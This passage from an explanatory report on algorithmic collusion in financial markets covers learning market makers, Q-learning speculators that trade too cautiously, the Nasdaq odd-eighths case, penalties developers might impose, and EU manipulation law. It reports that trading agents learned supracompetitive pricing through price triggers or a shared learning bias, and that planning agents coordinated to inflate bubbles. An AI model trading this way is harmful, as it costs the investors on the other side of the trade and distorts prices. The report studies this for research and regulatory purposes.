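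The competitive benchmark is a whole schedule of quotes for each dealer. Cont and Xiong calculated it by repeatedly working out each dealer's best reply to the others, which required knowing how often orders arrive, how customers choose among quotes and what inventory costs each dealer. They modelled collusion as a set of schedules that could not be changed to benefit one dealer without hurting another.

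The learning dealers had none of this information. Each used its own neural networks and learned from its own trading, yet their spreads were significantly above the competitive level. In the model, a dealer's quotes depend only on its own inventory, so once trained, a dealer cannot punish a rival for offering a better price. Punishment therefore doesn't seem necessary for wide spreads. Colliard (2025) presents further evidence from a market-making game where learning dealers set non-competitive prices even though the game leaves no room for tacit collusion.

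Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, also find that market-making algorithms can tacitly collude. Other researchers doubt that this matters outside simulations. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes experiments in which simple learning algorithms reached supracompetitive prices in some settings, but apparently only if all the dealers used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. Learning was also very slow, and the researchers concluded that regulators had no reason for concern.

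The objection that collusion takes too long to learn is weaker in finance than in retail. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) points out that dealers may learn to collude much faster than online shops because they trade so often. Twenty million learning periods take almost eight months at one per second, but less than six hours at a thousand per second.

### Speculators that trade too cautiously

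The most detailed study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), concerns investors rather than dealers. It adapts a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which an informed speculator tries to profit from private information without moving the price too much. The adapted model has several speculators, who trade a new short-lived asset each period and know its true value. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to that value. "Information-insensitive" investors buy more when the price falls below the asset's usual value and less when it rises above it. A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, and sets the price.

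Suppose the asset is usually worth $100 but is worth $112 today, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. Leaving out the noise traders, two speculators could do the following:

| Behaviour | Units each buys | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 108 | 16 and 16 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 and 3 | 106 | 18 and 18 |
| One holds back and the other makes its best reply | 3 and 4.5 | 107.50 | 13.50 and 20.25 |

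The payoffs have the same order as in Harrington's two-price game. Collusion here means buying too little, which keeps the price further from the true value and costs the investors on the other side of the trade.

An order of 3 isn't suspicious in itself, because three competing speculators would each buy exactly 3. To tell whether the order was collusive, a developer would need to know how many other traders had the same information. Knowing the true value doesn't solve this problem. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) suggests that in finance, collusion is better understood as a lasting departure from fundamental value than as a particular price level, but here the price is too low even under competition, by $4 with two speculators and $3 with three, compared with $6 when two collude.

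Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents. Each agent chose among 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last true value and the current true value. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each one once no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. The agents earned supracompetitive profits across a wide range of markets, but the reason depended on the amount of noise.

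**Price triggers.** When noise trading was light and there were many information-insensitive investors, two agents scored about 0.75 on the profit-based collusion index. They earned only about 10% more than two competitors would, because even a perfect cartel earns just 12.5% more in this market.

A speculator can't see its rival's order, but it can compare the last price with the last true value. In the example, a price of $107.50 instead of $106 suggests that somebody bought too much. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price and aggressively after a price that had moved too far.

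To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order from the noise traders. On average, the agents didn't react when it equalled 0.25% of a speculator's usual order. When it equalled 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount for each size, and slightly more aggressively in the one after. This is how a trigger should work, but it also means the agents punished each other for an order neither had placed.

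When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the collusion index dropped to zero. This is stronger evidence than the reaction alone because it shows that the high profits depended on the agents' ability to monitor prices. The strategies were still not a full equilibrium. Dou and colleagues report that small departures from them were unprofitable, which is a weaker test than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's search for the best long deviation.

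**A shared learning bias.** When noise trading was heavy, the agents ignored each other's deviations and still earned supracompetitive profits. Dou and colleagues trace this to the way Q-learning handles bad luck. Suppose both speculators compete, and one of them correctly estimates that buying 4 units earns 16 on average and buying 3 earns 15. Noise traders then happen to buy 20 units, so the price is $20 higher and the order of 4 loses 64. If the agent gives each new result a weight of 0.1, its estimate for 4 falls to

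0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−64) = 8.

The agent switches to 3. If the same bad luck recurs, the smaller order loses only 45 and its estimate falls to 9, so the agent still prefers it. If the noise traders had instead sold 20 units, the estimate for 4 would have risen to 24, but the agent would have kept choosing 4, and later results would have brought the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so agents are more likely to abandon them too early, and if both agents do this, both earn more.

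More noise in the market weakens collusion through price triggers but strengthens the learning bias. The agents' patience affects collusion through price triggers but has almost no effect on the bias. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity", and count both as collusion, though Harrington's definition would cover only the price-trigger mechanism.

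They also warn that limiting an agent's memory may prevent price triggers but make the learning bias worse. The bias may also be more likely than a trigger to persist after training. Hedge funds often train trading agents in simulated markets first, so an agent may later face rivals it has never traded with. A trigger that depends on a rival's behavior might then fail, as many retail agents' strategies did against unfamiliar rivals, but an agent that has learned to avoid large orders will avoid them against any rival.

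In newer work, the speculators can plan ahead and behave quite differently. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes agents that buy aggressively together to start a bubble, draw in investors who follow rising prices, and then coordinate their selling. A penalty on cautious trading would miss this strategy. All these results come from simulations, and Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank conference that data limitations make it difficult to study such agents in real markets.

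### The missing odd eighths

A famous real case involved human dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar in the early 1990s. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8). With only quarters left, the spread between the best bid and the best ask was at least $0.25, when it could have been $0.125.

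The dealers' avoidance of odd eighths suggested coordination because any one of them could have offered the best price in the market by quoting one. It is also hard to think of a cost that would lead dozens of dealers to quote $20.25 but not $20.125. Christie and Schultz could see the pattern without calculating the competitive spread, which makes this one of the few cases where prices alone gave investigators a strong lead.

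Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all the dealers changed together. A sudden fall in dealers' risks and costs is unlikely to explain the narrower spreads.

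Economists offered several innocent explanations:

- Traders may use round prices because they make negotiation quicker. Christie and Schultz tested this idea, which Lawrence Harris had proposed in 1991, and found that it couldn't explain the pattern.
- Brokers often sent orders to a preferred dealer that promised to match the best quote. A dealer that improved its quote might therefore win few extra orders. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this practice and the characteristics of each stock explain which fractions dealers used.
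- Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show that when prices can move only in fixed steps, competition doesn't necessarily push spreads down to cost. If a share is worth $20 and every dealer asks $20.125, cutting the price by an eighth leaves no profit. This is only partly an innocent explanation, because in their model dealers can also avoid odd eighths to widen the spread.

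The use of preferred dealers can explain why a better quote won little business, but not why so many dealers changed their quotes within a day of the news. Sudden changes were also common at other times. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) studied 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, and found that the switch often took no more than a day.

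The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department investigated. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), the SEC's investigation led Nasdaq to adopt new order-handling rules from January 1997. The most important rule changed the market for every dealer at once by adding the prices that dealers posted on private electronic networks to the public display of best quotes.

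A dealer could easily have escaped a penalty for avoiding odd eighths by bidding $20.125 and asking $20.375. Both prices are odd eighths, and the spread is still $0.25.

### Three penalties on a market maker

A cap on spreads has the same weakness as a cap on prices. Suppose a developer sets the cap at $0.40, the competitive spread when the share is worth $99 or $101. If volatility rises and the share is worth $98 or $102, a dealer that asks $100.20 will sell shares worth $100.40 on average. It loses $0.20 on each, so it does better to stop quoting, just when customers may most need to trade. A cap of $0.80 avoids this but lets dealers in the calmer market charge twice the competitive spread.

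A penalty on quotes that move together would apply almost continuously, because all competing dealers revise their quotes when news arrives, and a single trade can be news. In the table of competitive quotes, one purchase raises every dealer's bid from $99.80 to $100.00. Onger and Foscari also prove that in their market's competitive equilibrium, at least two dealers must quote the best bid and at least two must quote the best ask, since a dealer alone at the best ask could raise it slightly and earn more.

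The penalty on responding to a rival has to treat a rival's better quote as a defection. But matching a better quote is ordinary competition, since a dealer that doesn't follow when a rival cuts its ask from $100.40 to $100.30 may lose every buyer. For the speculators, the developer can't observe the defection, because an unusually large price movement could come from a rival's order or from a noise trader's. The punishment consists of trading more aggressively, which a competitor would also do.

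Regret works better here in one respect, because an agent can calculate it without knowing its rival's order or the number of informed traders. Suppose both speculators in the example buy 3 units at $106. Once the true value of $112 is known, each can use the price, its own order and that order's effect on the price to calculate that buying 4.5 units would have earned $20.25 instead of $18.

But in a noisy market, one period's shortfall mostly reflects luck. If noise traders buy 20 units, the price rises to $126, and with hindsight the agent should have sold 5.5 units, so its shortfall is 72.25 instead of 2.25. A developer would have to average the shortfall over many periods, and an error in the estimated price effect would bias the shortfall in every period.

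Onger and Foscari provide some theoretical support for using regret with dealers. They prove that if every dealer learns without internal regret, a close relative of swap regret, their average quotes approach competitive ones as the minimum price step shrinks. The proof requires an extra condition on the distribution of values, and it doesn't cover a market where only one dealer learns this way.

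### Market manipulation rules

Financial law may have an advantage over competition law because it already prohibits much conduct that one trader can commit alone. Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation to include trades and orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. This part of the definition doesn't mention intent, although a trader can defend itself by showing legitimate reasons and compliance with an accepted market practice. Article 12 also covers deception, false information and some specific tactics, such as using orders to disrupt a trading system.

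Tacit collusion fits this definition poorly. A dealer that quotes a wide spread is making a genuine offer, and a speculator that buys 3 units instead of 4 misleads nobody in the usual sense. A regulator could argue that the resulting price is artificial, but would then have to show what the price should have been. Article 12 mentions people who collaborate to gain a dominant position and fix prices, but agents that learned separately have not collaborated in any ordinary sense. The bubbles that Dou describes look easier to prosecute, because each agent's own purchases help push the price away from the asset's value and draw in other investors.

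Commentators disagree about whether the law has a gap. Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that Dou and colleagues use the word "collusion" for conduct that, by their own account, involves no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues think the law's focus on communication and shared intent leaves the harm largely unaddressed. They add that the Sherman Act applies to financial markets, and that manipulation with anticompetitive effects can involve both the Justice Department and the SEC. Goldstein similarly argues that legal tests designed for people may not suit software.

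European scholars have paid more attention to enforcement. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, consider manipulation and collusion together and emphasise that learning systems are "black boxes". *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* doubts that current rules deter misconduct by AI traders, since regulators may struggle to detect it across borders and to decide who is liable for a self-learning system's actions. These problems would remain even if lawmakers added tacit collusion to Article 12.
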